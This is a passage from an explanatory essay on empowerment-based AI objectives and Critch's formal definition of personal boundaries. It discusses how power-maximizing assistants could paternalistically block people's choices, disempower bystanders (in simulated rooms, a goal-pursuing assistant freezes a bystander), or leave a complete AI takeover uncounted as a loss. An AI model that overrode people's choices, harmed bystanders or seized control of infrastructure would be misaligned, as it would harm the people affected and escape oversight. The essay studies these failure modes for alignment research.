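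The argument also leaves out the fact that people gather power in order to use it. A woman who saves up to sail round the world eventually buys a boat, which leaves her with less money and fewer options. An AI that cares only about her power has no reason to want her to buy the boat.

In an experiment by Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, which Cannell cites in support, whether an AI assistant helped its partner depended on how far ahead it planned. A large reward lay at the end of a tunnel in a maze. An assistant that planned far ahead moved out of the way so that its partner could reach the reward, but one with a shorter horizon blocked the tunnel, because its partner would have few places to go inside it.

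### Spending power

Steven Byrnes objected that people want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake, not as a means to power. If a pill would relieve Ana's migraine but make her sleep all afternoon, a robot that maximizes her power would withhold it unless the pain limited what she could do today even more than the sleep would.

Cannell answered that fun is mostly a product of the same drive. Evolution favoured animals that gained control over their surroundings, and play and curiosity helped them do it. Byrnes accepted much of this history but denied that it settles what people want now. Friendship may have evolved because allies are useful, but an AI could replace it with enforceable contracts that coordinate people better, and remove the feelings of trust that were no longer needed. People might then be more powerful, but Byrnes would still consider the change a serious loss.

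Charlie Steiner, another AI safety researcher, argued that an AI that wants him to be powerful would oppose his using that power, since he might use it up. For example, if Ana has €10,000 invested at 5% a year, she will have €10,500 next year. Whatever she wants to buy, waiting another year leaves her able to buy more. A robot that always cares about her future options will therefore advise her to wait this year and give the same advice next year. Steiner expected such an AI to also persuade or alter him to want power for its own sake.

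Cannell replied that much apparent spending only converts one kind of power into another. For example, dinner with friends builds social influence, and a submarine trip provides a story to tell. He conceded that an expensive meal eaten alone is a real loss of power, and suggested that the AI could learn what people value in the short term and use power only as a guide to the long term. It could also learn how heavily people discount the future. This design is sensible, but it gives up part of the original claim, because short-term pleasures and impatience are facts about what people want.

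He also proposed giving the AI a deadline. An AI that maximizes the power people have in 2048 would have no reason to stop them from using it up in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would solve the specific problem of an AI that never lets people use up their power. But the AI would still have a reason to discourage them until the deadline, and someone who is already ninety might not live that long.

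The hardest case in the debate is a person who wants to give up all their options. The commenter JenniferRM imagined living for 500 years, climbing mountains and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and then deciding that she had had enough. She asked how an AI that maximized her power would react to her wish to die. Cannell replied that it would never want her to give up, though by then she might be too powerful for that to matter. She answered that the design had failed if she had to overpower or negotiate with the AI to get something she might validly want.

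Cannell then argued that preventing suicide is a point in the theory's favour. He described Bob, a happy man who becomes suicidal when a cosmic ray causes a benign tumour in his brain. Before the accident, Bob would have wanted someone to intervene, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure. The argument is convincing for Bob, but it relies on what he wanted rather than on how many options he has. It also doesn't cover a person with a settled decision to die and an incurable condition, and another commenter pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia in such cases.

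### Options that harm people who never use them

In bargaining, an extra option can leave someone worse off even if she chooses well and is free to ignore it. The economist Thomas Schelling described such cases in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose a union's members earn 100 and a strike would leave them with 85. If their leader has the authority to accept 90, the employer can hold out for 90, and the leader does best to agree. If the members have forbidden him to accept any cut, the employer has to pay 100 or face a strike that would cost it more, so the members end up with 10 more than if he had been free to accept less.

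Counting outcomes doesn't reveal the damage. The leader can bring about a wage of 90 or a strike if he has the authority to accept a cut, and a wage of 100 or a strike if he doesn't, so he controls 1 bit in both cases. An AI that failed to predict the employer's response would do worse, because it would count the authority as a gain.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin extended Schelling's point in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982). A night cashier is safer if he can't open the safe, because robbers have no reason to threaten him. An AI with a good world model could handle this case, because if robbers shoot the cashier, he loses all his options. In other cases, an extra option can hurt people without any later loss of power. Pomona College's notes on Dworkin give the example of parents whose child has Down's syndrome. Prenatal tests and legal abortion together have made having such a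 child more a matter of choice and less one of chance, so other people can hold the parents responsible for it.

The philosopher J. David Velleman, in *Against the Right to Die*, explains why an option can leave someone worse off even if she never uses it. If he invites someone to dinner, she can come or refuse, but she can no longer be absent without having refused. The number of outcomes open to her has risen from one to two, a gain of one bit, but she may have preferred the outcome she lost.

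Velleman applies this to terminally ill patients who have a legal right to euthanasia. To set aside worries about mistakes, he assumes that every patient decides perfectly. Even so, once a patient can choose to die, other people will regard her survival as her decision and may expect her to justify it. Because she depends on their company and respect, and they may be tired or short of money, she may reasonably conclude that dying is her best choice, although she would have been better off without the option. He compares this to duelling, which men in some societies accepted because refusing would have disgraced them. He suggests that doctors could have permission to provide euthanasia without patients having a right to it.

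The same option can help other people who haven't used it. *An Institutional Right to Die Neither Coercive Nor Immoral* answers Velleman with the case of Brittany Maynard, who had incurable brain cancer and moved to Oregon to have access to assisted dying under its law. She wrote that having the choice gave her peace at a time of fear and pain. Whether the option helps or harms a patient depends on her family, her beliefs and the attitudes of the people around her, which a count of her options leaves out.

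An AI cannot always solve this problem by first asking people whether they want an option. *Against the Right to Die* points out that asking someone whether she would like an invitation is almost as awkward as inviting her, and that asking a student whether he wants to be offered extra lessons already suggests he is falling behind. In such cases, somebody has to decide in advance, on the person's behalf, which offers not to make.

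### Flexibility and temptation

Economists have two well-known formulas for the value of a menu, and they disagree about extra options. David Kreps, in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), described a person who doesn't yet know what she will want. She values a menu A at

V(A) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s), over the options x in A

where s is a mood she might be in later, p(s) is its probability and u is how much she would enjoy the option in that mood. If Ana is equally likely to want salad or cake tonight, and gets 10 from the dish she wants and 4 from the other, a restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 7 to her. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10. Under this formula an extra option never lowers the value of a menu.

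Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), described a person who knows what she wants and expects to be tempted. Their formula is

V(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), over the options x and y in A

Here u is how good an option is by her own considered judgement, and v is how tempting it is. Suppose salad has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and cake has a u of 4 and a v of 5. An evening at a restaurant that serves only salad is worth 10. If the restaurant also serves cake, Ana still orders salad, because 10 is more than 4 + 5, but resisting the cake takes self-control, which reduces the evening's worth to 10 − 5 = 5. If the cake had a v of 8, she would order it and the evening would be worth 4.

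Adding cake therefore raises the value of a salad restaurant by 3 in the first example and lowers it by 5 in the second. Ana goes from one possible dinner to two in both examples, so a robot that chooses by the number of possible dinners would add the cake in both. To do better, it would have to know whether she is undecided or trying to keep a resolution.

People sometimes give up options on purpose. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered some customers an account they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or amount they had set. The account paid no extra interest, and 28% of those offered it accepted. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account, including those who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. A robot that kept every withdrawal possible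 would have removed the account's only advantage.

### What experiments on choice overload have found

Too many options might also confuse people or put them off choosing. People who face a long list often simplify it before looking closely. They may ignore important differences or discard the candidates who are least like the rest, so a longer list can leave them considering a narrower range. *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior* (2026) notes that a longer list could not make the best available choice worse if evaluating options took no time or effort.

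The most famous evidence comes from Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper's *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000). They set up a tasting stand in a Californian supermarket with either 6 or 24 kinds of jam. The first two rows of the table give the results that *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* reports, and the third row is their product.

| | 6 jams | 24 jams |
|---|---|---|
| Passers-by who stopped | 40% | 60% |
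| Those who stopped and then bought jam | 30% | 3% |
| All passers-by who stopped and bought jam | 12% | 1.8% |

The larger display attracted more people, who may have been less interested in jam to begin with. That cannot explain the whole result, because the larger display also sold far less per passer-by.

Benjamin Scheibehenne and his colleagues tried to repeat the jam study and a similar one with chocolates, and found no sign of the effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) then combined 50 published and unpublished experiments with about 5,000 participants. The average effect was almost exactly zero, but the results varied widely. Extra options did harm in some experiments and helped in others, and the researchers could not explain why.

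*Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) used 99 results from about 7,200 participants to identify four conditions that make overload more likely: the decision is difficult, for example because time is short; the set of options is complex, with none clearly best; people are unsure what they prefer; and they have to choose something rather than just browse. The most plausible reading of the two analyses is that overload occurs in some situations but is absent in many others.

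Recent results are also mixed. In a field experiment with 1.6 million customers of an online retailer, Long and colleagues (2024) found that purchases rose and then fell as the retailer recommended more products. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, an experiment on mental health exercises, people offered 4 or 16 exercises seemed more likely to do one, and were more satisfied with their decision, than people offered only one. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload*, a laboratory study that recorded brain activity and eye movements, found that making decisions easier did not relieve overload.

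This evidence gives little support for a robot locking 81 of Ana's hundred doors. Heitzig and Potham's formula for the best menu size assumes that each extra item makes her more likely to pick the wrong one, but most of the experiments measured whether people bought something and how they felt about it, not whether they got what they had wanted. Someone who already knows she wants the garden is also unlikely to suffer from overload, according to Chernev and colleagues' conditions. A robot would need to know how sure Ana is of what she wants before it could tell whether the other doors bother her.

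The experiments also mostly involve small purchases that take a few minutes, so they provide little evidence about the freedom to choose a career, a partner or a religion. In *Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness*, Inglehart and colleagues (2008) compared surveys from 56 countries and found that people were happier where they felt they had more free choice and control over their lives. This is a correlation, and feeling in control is different from having many options, but it counts against the idea that people in free societies generally have too much choice.

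### Always about to begin

Many of the decisions people care about most are valuable because they close other options. Suppose Ana could commit herself for life to any one of eight partners. Each marriage is a goal she can reach in one step, with a discount factor of 0.99 and the exponent ζ set to 2. Before she decides, her goal-attainment power is log₂(8 × 0.99²) = 2.97 bits. Once she marries, she has attained one goal and lost the other seven, so her power is 0 bits. A robot that maximizes this number would therefore favor her staying unmarried, with all eight options open.

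It would have the same reason to withhold the marriage certificate as Heitzig and Potham's robot has to withhold the coma pill. It could also use a gentler method and keep Ana single by continuing to introduce her to interesting people. According to *Mate Choice Plurality, Choice Overload, and Singlehood*, a daily user of the dating app Tinder sees an average of 140 potential partners a day, and people with access to more profiles search more.

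Retirement raises a similar problem. A surgeon who stops operating gradually loses the skill and the licence she would need to return, so an AI that valued her options would encourage her to keep practising. She could follow its advice at every age and never retire, much as the lunar lander hovered instead of landing.

Cannell acknowledges that an AI empowering a narrowly defined group of people might try to end reproduction, but he expects less of a problem if it empowers humanity in general. Heitzig and Potham's formula for total power makes that doubtful, at least if every newborn is simply added to the sum. Two parents with 10 bits of power each have a total of 9 bits. If their child also had 10 bits, the total would fall to −log₂(3 × 2⁻¹⁰), or about 8.4 bits, although neither parent had lost any power. A newborn with 0 bits would bring the total down to about zero. An AI that maximized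 this total would have a reason to prevent births unless the formula were changed to handle new people differently.

Some commitments increase a person's power, and an AI with enough foresight would support them. If Ana could break any contract without consequences, no bank would lend her the money to start a business. A binding loan agreement therefore gives her more options later, and the AI would help her sign it. It would judge a wedding vow the same way, as a good decision only if it led to enough new options. But the couple may want to be bound to each other even if that leaves them with fewer options.

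### Whether a floor does better

Most of these problems come from using options as a target rather than a floor. If Ana has 10 bits and the AI only has to keep her above 2, she can give up 1 bit by marrying and another by retiring. The AI gains nothing by keeping her prepared for other lives or by offering her cake. It can also let her spend her savings, as long as she keeps enough to live on. This fails if the floor is set at her current 10 bits, because any commitment that closes more options than it opens would breach it.

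A low floor also suits a definition of catastrophe because it can ignore minor problems such as an awkward invitation or a badly chosen jam. A target, by contrast, could lead an AI to prevent everyone from marrying, having children or dying, which might itself be a catastrophe.

The floor most restricts the people who have the fewest options. Suppose a man in a nursing home has 2.5 bits and wants to make a promise that would take away 1. Ana could make the same promise freely, but the AI would have to stop him because he would be left with 1.5, which is below the floor. A monk who has given away his possessions and vowed never to leave his monastery might already be below the floor, in which case the AI would have to press on him options he has renounced. The AI would also have to refuse anyone who asked for help to die, even someone with an incurable illness.

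Designers could exempt losses that people choose for themselves. The AI would then need to tell a free choice from one made under pressure, and Velleman's patient shows how hard that is, since she chooses rationally and nobody has threatened her. The AI would also need a rule for people who change their minds. Ana might ask the robot at 6 p.m. to lock the drinks cabinet until morning and ignore anything she says later, then ask it at midnight to open the cabinet. She has plenty of other options either way, so the floor permits the robot to obey either request. To choose between them, the robot has to decide which one expresses what Ana wants.

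## When one person's power reduces another's

Suppose Ana now shares the house with Ben, and the robot works only for her. If it clears boxes out of her way by stacking them in front of his door, her power rises and his falls, but a measure of her power alone doesn't include his loss.

Yang and colleagues call this *bystander disempowerment*. They give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to organize their work. The assistant doesn't have to intend any harm, or even know what the others are trying to do. Their definition compares two assistants in the same surroundings:

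D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time with later steps discounted. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. Suppose that with the reference assistant, Ben's actions carry 2 bits of information at each of ten steps about where he will end up, and with Ana's robot they carry 1 bit. Without discounting, D is 20 − 10 = 10 bits.

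Yang and her co-authors also prove a theorem about trade-off actions, which increase the user's present and future empowerment and reduce the bystander's. If the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant, and the extra losses exceed the bystander's other gains, the bystander ends up with less power. For example, if each trade-off takes at least half a bit from Ben and the robot makes six more of them than the reference assistant would, he loses at least 3 bits, and the robot disempowers him unless its other actions make up the loss. The theorem is close to simple accounting and doesn't predict how often a trained assistant will choose such actions, so the researchers had to find out by experiment.

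### Four hundred small rooms

The experiments used simulated rooms, each five squares by five, with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander walked to their goals, and whenever one of them arrived, a new goal appeared elsewhere. Each room started with boxes next to the user, so there was usually something for the assistant to do. One type of assistant maximized the user's empowerment. The other tried to help the user reach a particular goal. The main text describes this goal as inferred, but an appendix says the assistant could observe it. The table gives the share of rooms in which the bystander lost power, with 100 rooms in each row.

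| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two columns could easily be due to chance in the first two rows, but not in the last two. Greater ability did not always make an assistant more harmful. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so it is less likely to obstruct the bystander by accident. In these rooms, the assistant that ignored what the user wanted was safer for the bystander than the goal-pursuing assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-pursuing assistant froze the bystander to stop movements it treated as interference.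 The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

Some of these results are hard to interpret because the reference assistant acted at random. In one room, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. The researchers count this as disempowerment by omission. But an assistant that did nothing would also have left the box there, so the bystander lost power only by comparison with an assistant that sometimes moved it by accident. The figure of 27% may also be too low, because a random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so, which makes a trained assistant that rarely does look harmless by comparison. The percentages also measure only how often bystanders lost power, not how much they lost.

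One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 other rooms, where people had to pick up a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. This rate is far higher than in the table, so the layout matters as well as the objective. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 rooms and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less. The researchers leave open whether the user should have to accept that loss. They add that the assistant would need to know what actions each bystander could take, which may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

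### Adding up people's power

A plain sum also lets one person's gain hide another's loss. If Ana and Ben have 3 bits each, the sum is 6. If she has 6 and he has 1, the sum is 7, so the robot would prefer to leave him with almost nothing. The total that Heitzig and Potham use guards against this. Its general form is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

I is each person's power in bits, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the total favours people with little power. Earlier sections used ξ = 1. With that value, two people with 3 bits each contribute ⅛ + ⅛ = ¼ to the sum inside the logarithm, so P is 2 bits. If Ana has 6 bits and Ben has 1, the sum is 1/64 + ½ = 0.516 and P is about 0.96 bits. P can't reach 1 bit while Ben has only 1 bit, however much power Ana gains.

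Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from much the same axioms they use for individual power, applied to people instead of goals. The total therefore depends only on how much power people have, not on who they are. These axioms allow three kinds of formula: a plain sum, one that favours the powerful and one that favours the weak. They also require that transferring power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, and only the formula that favours the weak meets this requirement.

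Because P ignores who people are, the total stays the same if Ana and Ben swap their amounts of power, leaving her with 1 bit and him with 6. An AI guided only by P would therefore treat a theft the same as the return of stolen property.

The value of ξ determines how well the formula protects a person's last bit of choice. Suppose everyone has 1 bit and one person falls to zero. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to k other people can make up for this if

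k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ at 1, the person is protected against gains to one other person, and with ξ at 3, against gains to seven. To protect someone's last bit against gains to everyone else on Earth, ξ would have to be about 33. But an AI with that setting would reduce eight billion people from 20 bits to 3 if this raised one person from 1 bit to 1.01. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their level of inequality aversion may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

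In an appendix, they suggest that a robot could serve one person as long as humanity's total power does not fall in the long run. If Ana and Ben were the only people and started with 3 bits each, the robot could increase Ana's power by any amount but could not reduce Ben's power to 2 bits. This rule protects Ben better than the assistants in Yang's experiments would, though he could still lose nearly a third of his bits. The protection nearly disappears in a large population, as the eight-billion-person example in an earlier section showed.

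Adding up individuals' power can also miss power that people have only as a group. Suppose ten million people vote in an election between two evenly matched candidates. Whichever candidate a voter supports has about a 50% chance of winning, so if only the result counts and ζ is 2, her power over it is log₂(2 × ½²) = −1 bit. If an AI abolished the election and always appointed the first candidate, the outcome would be certain and her power would be 0 bits. Everyone's measured power would rise by 1 bit, although the voters had lost all control over who governs them.

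Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that the total could include what groups can achieve together. The total would then reflect the loss, because a majority acting together could have elected either candidate. But the number of groups doubles with each additional person, so someone would have to decide which groups to include.

### Giving power to people who may misuse it

Heitzig and Potham hypothesize that their robot would avoid giving people the means to harm others, but this is hard to assess because they have not studied people's ability to affect one another's power.

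Suppose Ana and Ben can each reach eight rooms, which gives them 3 bits of power each, and the robot could install a switch that lets Ana lock Ben's door. She could then bring about sixteen outcomes, since she could be in any of eight rooms with Ben either free or shut in. Her power would rise to 4 bits, the same as if she had gained eight new rooms. Only the loss the robot predicts for Ben counts against the switch. If she shuts him in 10% of the time, he has a 90% chance of reaching whichever room he wants, and his power is log₂(8 × 0.9²) = 2.7 bits. With ξ = 1, the total rises from 2 bits to 2.2, so the robot has a reason to install the switch.

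Stronger inequality aversion reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. With ξ at 1, the switch raises the total as long as Ana uses it less than 18% of the time. The limit falls to 10% if ξ is 3 and to about 3% if ξ is 10, but no finite ξ brings it to zero.

The robot also needs to estimate how often Ana will use the switch. In Heitzig and Potham's formula, the robot averages over all the goals other people might have. If it gives Ana's sixteen possible goals equal weight, it will expect her to shut Ben in half the time, because eight of the goals involve doing so. The total would then fall to 0.8 bits, and the robot would refuse to install the switch. To predict 10% instead, it needs to know how often people want to shut their housemates in, but the measure was meant to work without this kind of knowledge about what people want.

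The problem is more serious for harms that are rare but enormous. Suppose an AI could give everyone on Earth a tool that raises each person's power from 10 bits to 11, but any user could also use it to start a pandemic that kills everyone. If the dead count as having 0 bits and ξ and the other exponents are 1, the AI would release the tool as long as the chance of the pandemic was below 1 in 2,047. At that threshold, the expected number of deaths is about four million.

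The limit is very sensitive to the settings. If the designers divided every goal into about a thousand variations, everyone would have 10 more bits, and the AI would accept a risk of only about one in two million. Setting ξ to 2 with the original list of goals would give a similar limit of about one in 1.4 million. Whether the AI releases a tool that could end humanity therefore depends on choices that its designers might have made for other reasons.

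Even the loosest of these limits requires the AI to predict people's behaviour very precisely. With eight billion users acting independently, a total risk of 1 in 2,047 allows each user about a 1 in 16 trillion chance of starting the pandemic. No record of ordinary behaviour could establish a probability that small. If the AI instead treated mass murder as one of a thousand equally likely goals, it would expect millions of users to attempt it, and would refuse to release the tool or anything else that could be used for such an attack.

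The calculation also depends on keeping the victims in the sum after they die. If Ana and Ben have 3 bits each and Ben is removed from the sum when he dies, the total rises from 2 bits to 3. An AI that counted only the living would have a reason to kill people, even those who had done nothing to reduce anyone else's power.

### Whether total freedom can grow

One view in political philosophy implies that an AI could never increase freedom overall. Hillel Steiner's *Individual Liberty* (1975) argues that being free to do something means controlling the physical things it requires. If Ana controls a room, Ben doesn't, so on this view others lose whatever freedom one person gains, and total liberty stays constant. *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory*, which reprints a critical review of Steiner's later book, quotes his remark that we "unavoidably restrict one another's freedom".

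Total power measured in bits is not constant, so an assistant can make its user more powerful without disempowering somebody else. If the robot teaches Ben to read a map that Ana can already read, he can reach more places and she can reach as many as before. If it bolts all four of his doors, he loses 2 bits and nobody has to gain any. Steiner's argument works best for things that only one person can use at a time, such as a bathroom or a meeting room, which are also the things people are most likely to compete for.

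Adding up people's freedom can obscure even a large improvement. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3* calls maximizing freedom arguably incoherent, and considers the abolition of slavery in the United States, where the comparison seems easy. On Steiner's view, abolition transferred control over labour from slaveholders to the people they had enslaved, so the total did not change. A plain sum of bits could even fall. If a slaveholder went from 6 bits to 3 and an enslaved person from 1 bit to 3, the sum would drop from 7 to 6. Heitzig and Potham's total would rise from 0.96 bits to 2, because it gives more weight to the person who had less. This is a strong argument for inequality aversion, but it also shows that the formula includes a judgement about fairness as well as a measurement of power.

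### Open doors and a doorkeeper

Having many options may not make someone free if another person can take them away at will. Isaiah Berlin's "negative" liberty, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, concerns the area in which people can act without interference from others. The philosopher Philip Pettit considers this too weak. In his view, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), he compares the slave's position to having open doors with a doorkeeper who could close any of them. He adds that if freedom required only noninterference, people could make themselves free by flattering whoever had power over them.

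Heitzig and Potham's measure has this weakness because it calculates what people can attain from how the AI expects itself to behave. If the robot holds the keys to Ana's four doors and expects never to lock them, she has 2 bits, the same as if it had no keys. If it expects to lock her out of a room 1% of the time, she has 1.97 bits. An AI that controlled every lock, bank account and power station in the world could therefore calculate that human power was as high as ever, as long as it expected to behave well. A definition of catastrophe based on this measure would then not count a complete takeover as a loss.

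*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* predicts people's behaviour by assuming that they expect the worst from the robot. Under that assumption, Ana can't count on leaving the hall until the robot binds itself not to lock the doors. This is closer to Pettit's view than the paper's calculation of people's power, which is based on what the robot will actually do.

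Using the worst case to measure power as well would give the robot a strong reason to surrender its keys. It would also rule out Ana's switch, because she could keep Ben in his room for good, even if she was unlikely to. But almost anyone could kill a neighbour with a kitchen knife, so a worst case that included every possible act would leave everybody with no power. Pettit avoids this by asking whether people can interfere as they please and get away with it, which depends on laws, courts and police. An AI would have to model all of these to distinguish a master who has a whip from a neighbour who merely owns a knife.

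Ian Carter and the philosopher Matthew Kramer defend negative liberty and think it can account for domination without Pettit's definition. They argue that a person under someone else's power loses combinations of actions. A slave may be able to go to the market, for example, but not to insult his master and then go to the market. To reflect this, goal-attainment power would have to include goals such as "reach the garden after refusing to do what the robot asked". The measure would then register Ana's loss if the robot punishes disobedience. But it would still not count the power of a robot that could lock every door and expected never to do so, even if she insulted it.

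### Leaving out options to dominate

Another remedy is to give a person little or no credit for options that would reduce other people's power. If the robot ignores the eight outcomes in which Ana shuts Ben in, the switch leaves her with 3 bits instead of 4. Ben still falls to 2.7 bits if she uses the switch 10% of the time, so the total drops from 2 bits to 1.84 and the robot refuses to install it. With ξ at 1, the robot would also refuse if it gave each of those outcomes some weight, as long as that was less than about 31% of the weight of an ordinary goal.

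The robot could identify options that reduce other people's power without knowing what anyone wants. It would calculate everyone's power once with all goals included, then give less weight to the goals that leave somebody else with less power. This method would give the same low weight to a burglar's plan to break into a house and a family's plan to buy the last house on the market, since each leaves somebody else with fewer options. It would also give little weight to jailing a murderer, opening a shop that takes customers from a rival, or leaving a violent husband who depends on his wife's income.

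To separate these cases, the robot would need to distinguish losses people may impose on others from losses that require consent. It could follow existing law, but the law in 1850 protected slaveholders. Giving zero weight to options to dominate others doesn't rule them out either, because the robot might still install Ana's switch if the same device opened enough new rooms for her.

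## Defining the boundary of a person

Unlike a family who buy the last house on the market, a burglar comes into somebody's home uninvited. Boundary proposals are built around this difference. An AI can detect such an entry only if someone has defined where a person ends and the rest of the world begins. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, gave a definition that covers any living system and has four conditions:

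- The system is a part of the world.
- It has a boundary that approximately separates its interior from everything else, so that neither affects the other directly.
- The boundary has passive features, which carry influence inward, and active features, which carry influence outward.
- The boundary and the interior together make decisions that keep all four conditions true.

### Channels and leaks

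Critch treats the world as a sequence of complete states, each of which depends only on the one before. He splits every state into four parts that cover everything without overlapping. The table shows these four parts in Ana's case.

| Part | For Ana | What may directly affect its next state |
|---|---|---|
| Interior, V (Critch's "viscera") | organs, thoughts, memories | V, A, P |
| Active boundary, A | speech and movements | V, A, P |
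| Passive boundary, P | what reaches her eyes, ears and skin | A, P, E |
| Environment, E | the house, the robot, other people | A, P, E |

When a phone rings, the sound changes the state of a person's ears, which then change the state of her brain. If she answers, her brain moves her mouth, and her mouth moves the air. The definition excludes effects that skip these steps, such as those of a device in the wall that acts directly on her brain.

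Statisticians use the term *Markov blanket* for a set of variables that makes the inside and the outside of a system independent once its values are known. Critch's boundary is an approximate Markov blanket with separate channels for each direction. It has to be approximate because real people leak. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language account of his essay, mentions airborne viruses, which affect people in ways they cannot control, and brain waves, which spread into the surroundings. Critch measures the leaks in bits:

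Infiltration = Agg I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E)

Letters without a prime stand for the present, and letters with a prime stand for the next step. The vertical bar means "given". Infiltration is the information that the environment adds about Ana's next interior state and actions, for an observer who already knows her present interior, actions and perceptions. Agg combines the values from different moments, for example by taking their average or maximum.

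Suppose someone hides a transmitter in Ana's wall that acts directly on her brain. Every minute, a coin toss sets it to one of two signals. The signal works one time in ten, putting some of her neurons into a pattern that is specific to that signal and never occurs otherwise. An observer who knows the setting can predict one extra bit about her brain in a tenth of all minutes, so infiltration is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 bits.

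Infiltration is much lower if the patterns look ordinary. Suppose that in the other nine minutes her neurons fall into one of the same two patterns at random. The pattern then matches the transmitter's signal 55% of the time, and infiltration is 1 − 0.993 = 0.007 bits. This is about fourteen times lower, even though the transmitter interferes with her brain just as often. If the transmitter always sent the same signal, infiltration would be zero however strongly it affected her, because an observer would learn nothing from its setting.

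The result also depends on the choice of Agg. If a single 1-bit intrusion happens in a year, the average per minute is about 0.000002 bits, while the maximum is 1 bit. The maximum is better for rare and serious intrusions, but it is the same for one 1-bit intrusion as for a thousand.

Exfiltration measures leaks in the other direction, out of the person. If a scanner reads which of the four doors Ana has privately chosen, and each was equally likely, exfiltration in that minute is 2 bits. If she announces her choice, exfiltration is zero because the information leaves through her speech.

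For the same reason, a lie told to Ana causes no infiltration, because it enters through her ears. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* objected that it "doesn't help very much" to know that attackers can reach a mind only through its recognized channels. This is a serious gap in a definition meant to cover powerful AI systems, which may be able to change what people believe and do just by talking to them.

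### Keeping the boundary in place

Critch's fourth condition excludes things like a sealed jar, which leaks very little but does nothing to stay sealed. He describes a living system's choices with a *decision rule*, which predicts the next state of the interior (V) and the active boundary (A) from V, A and the passive boundary (P) alone. Because the rule leaves out the environment, any infiltration makes it less accurate.

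In the first version of the transmitter example, the best possible rule gives a 90% chance to no signal and 5% to each pattern. The pattern that matches the setting actually has a 10% chance, and the other has none. Critch suggests the Kullback–Leibler divergence as one measure of error. It is a standard way to measure how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. Here it is 0.1 × log₂(0.10/0.05) = 0.1 bits, the same as the infiltration. By this measure, no decision rule can have an average error below the infiltration. A rule can therefore keep describing Ana well only if her boundary stays fairly intact and her own choices do not destroy it.

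The rule describes a person's actions whether or not they are wise, so a foolish decision is still hers. Critch adds a matching rule for the environment, and this rule leaves out her interior. She survives only if both rules stay roughly accurate, which requires sensible choices and hospitable enough surroundings.

The decision rule also distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. DNA crosses both boundaries, but neither cell violates the other, because each cell's own decision process opened its membrane and keeps working. By the same reasoning, an injection violates Ana's boundary if someone gives it to her secretly while she sleeps, but not if she asks for it.

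An AI therefore cannot recognize a violation from infiltration alone, but must also know what Ana has decided to let in. That is much less than knowing everything she wants, but it is still a fact about her will. The example of the cells also leaves out deception. If a nurse lies about what is in the syringe, Ana's decision process still works and opens the boundary.

The fourth condition fits some people badly. One commenter asked whether a growing child acquires full boundaries at ten, fifteen or twenty, and how to treat a dying person who loses agency over several years. If a person's boundary depends on their ability to maintain it, it weakens when they most need protection. A hunger striker who is ready to die also fits badly, because her decisions are clearly her own but do not keep her alive.

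Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, praised the essay but doubted that every boundary divides neatly into active and passive features. When Ana shakes hands, for example, both people control the pressure on her palm. Critch replied that one could use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to determine which side controls each feature more. If Ana contributed 51% of the pressure, all of it would count as her action. Garrabrant still found this too approximate.

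Garrabrant had proposed a simpler model, *Cartesian frames*, in 2020. A frame is a table with a row for everything the agent could do, a column for everything the environment could do, and the resulting world in each cell. For Ana, the rows could be the doors she might try and the columns the sets of doors the robot might lock. Critch describes his own definition as much like a Cartesian frame extended over time, with the agent divided into boundary and interior. This division matters for safety because a frame shows what Ana can bring about but has no separate interior for anything to intrude into.

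### Following a body that moves

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued that Markov blankets cannot represent the boundary of anything that moves unpredictably. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* explains his objection with a grasshopper that may hop left or right, depending on what it senses. In a detailed physical model, each variable describes a small region of space at one moment, and a Markov blanket is a fixed set of these variables. A blanket that encloses both of the grasshopper's possible paths also encloses empty air, while one that encloses only the places where the grasshopper is certain to be leaves out part of the grasshopper.

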